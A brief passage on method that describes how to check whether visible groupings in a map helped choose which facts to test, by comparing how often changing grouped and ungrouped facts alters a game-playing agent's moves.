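One way to reduce this bias is to list the facts that could matter to a player before drawing the map, and to test some that turn out to have no visible group. If changing those facts alters the agent's moves as often as changing the facts with visible groups, the groups didn't help in deciding what to test.
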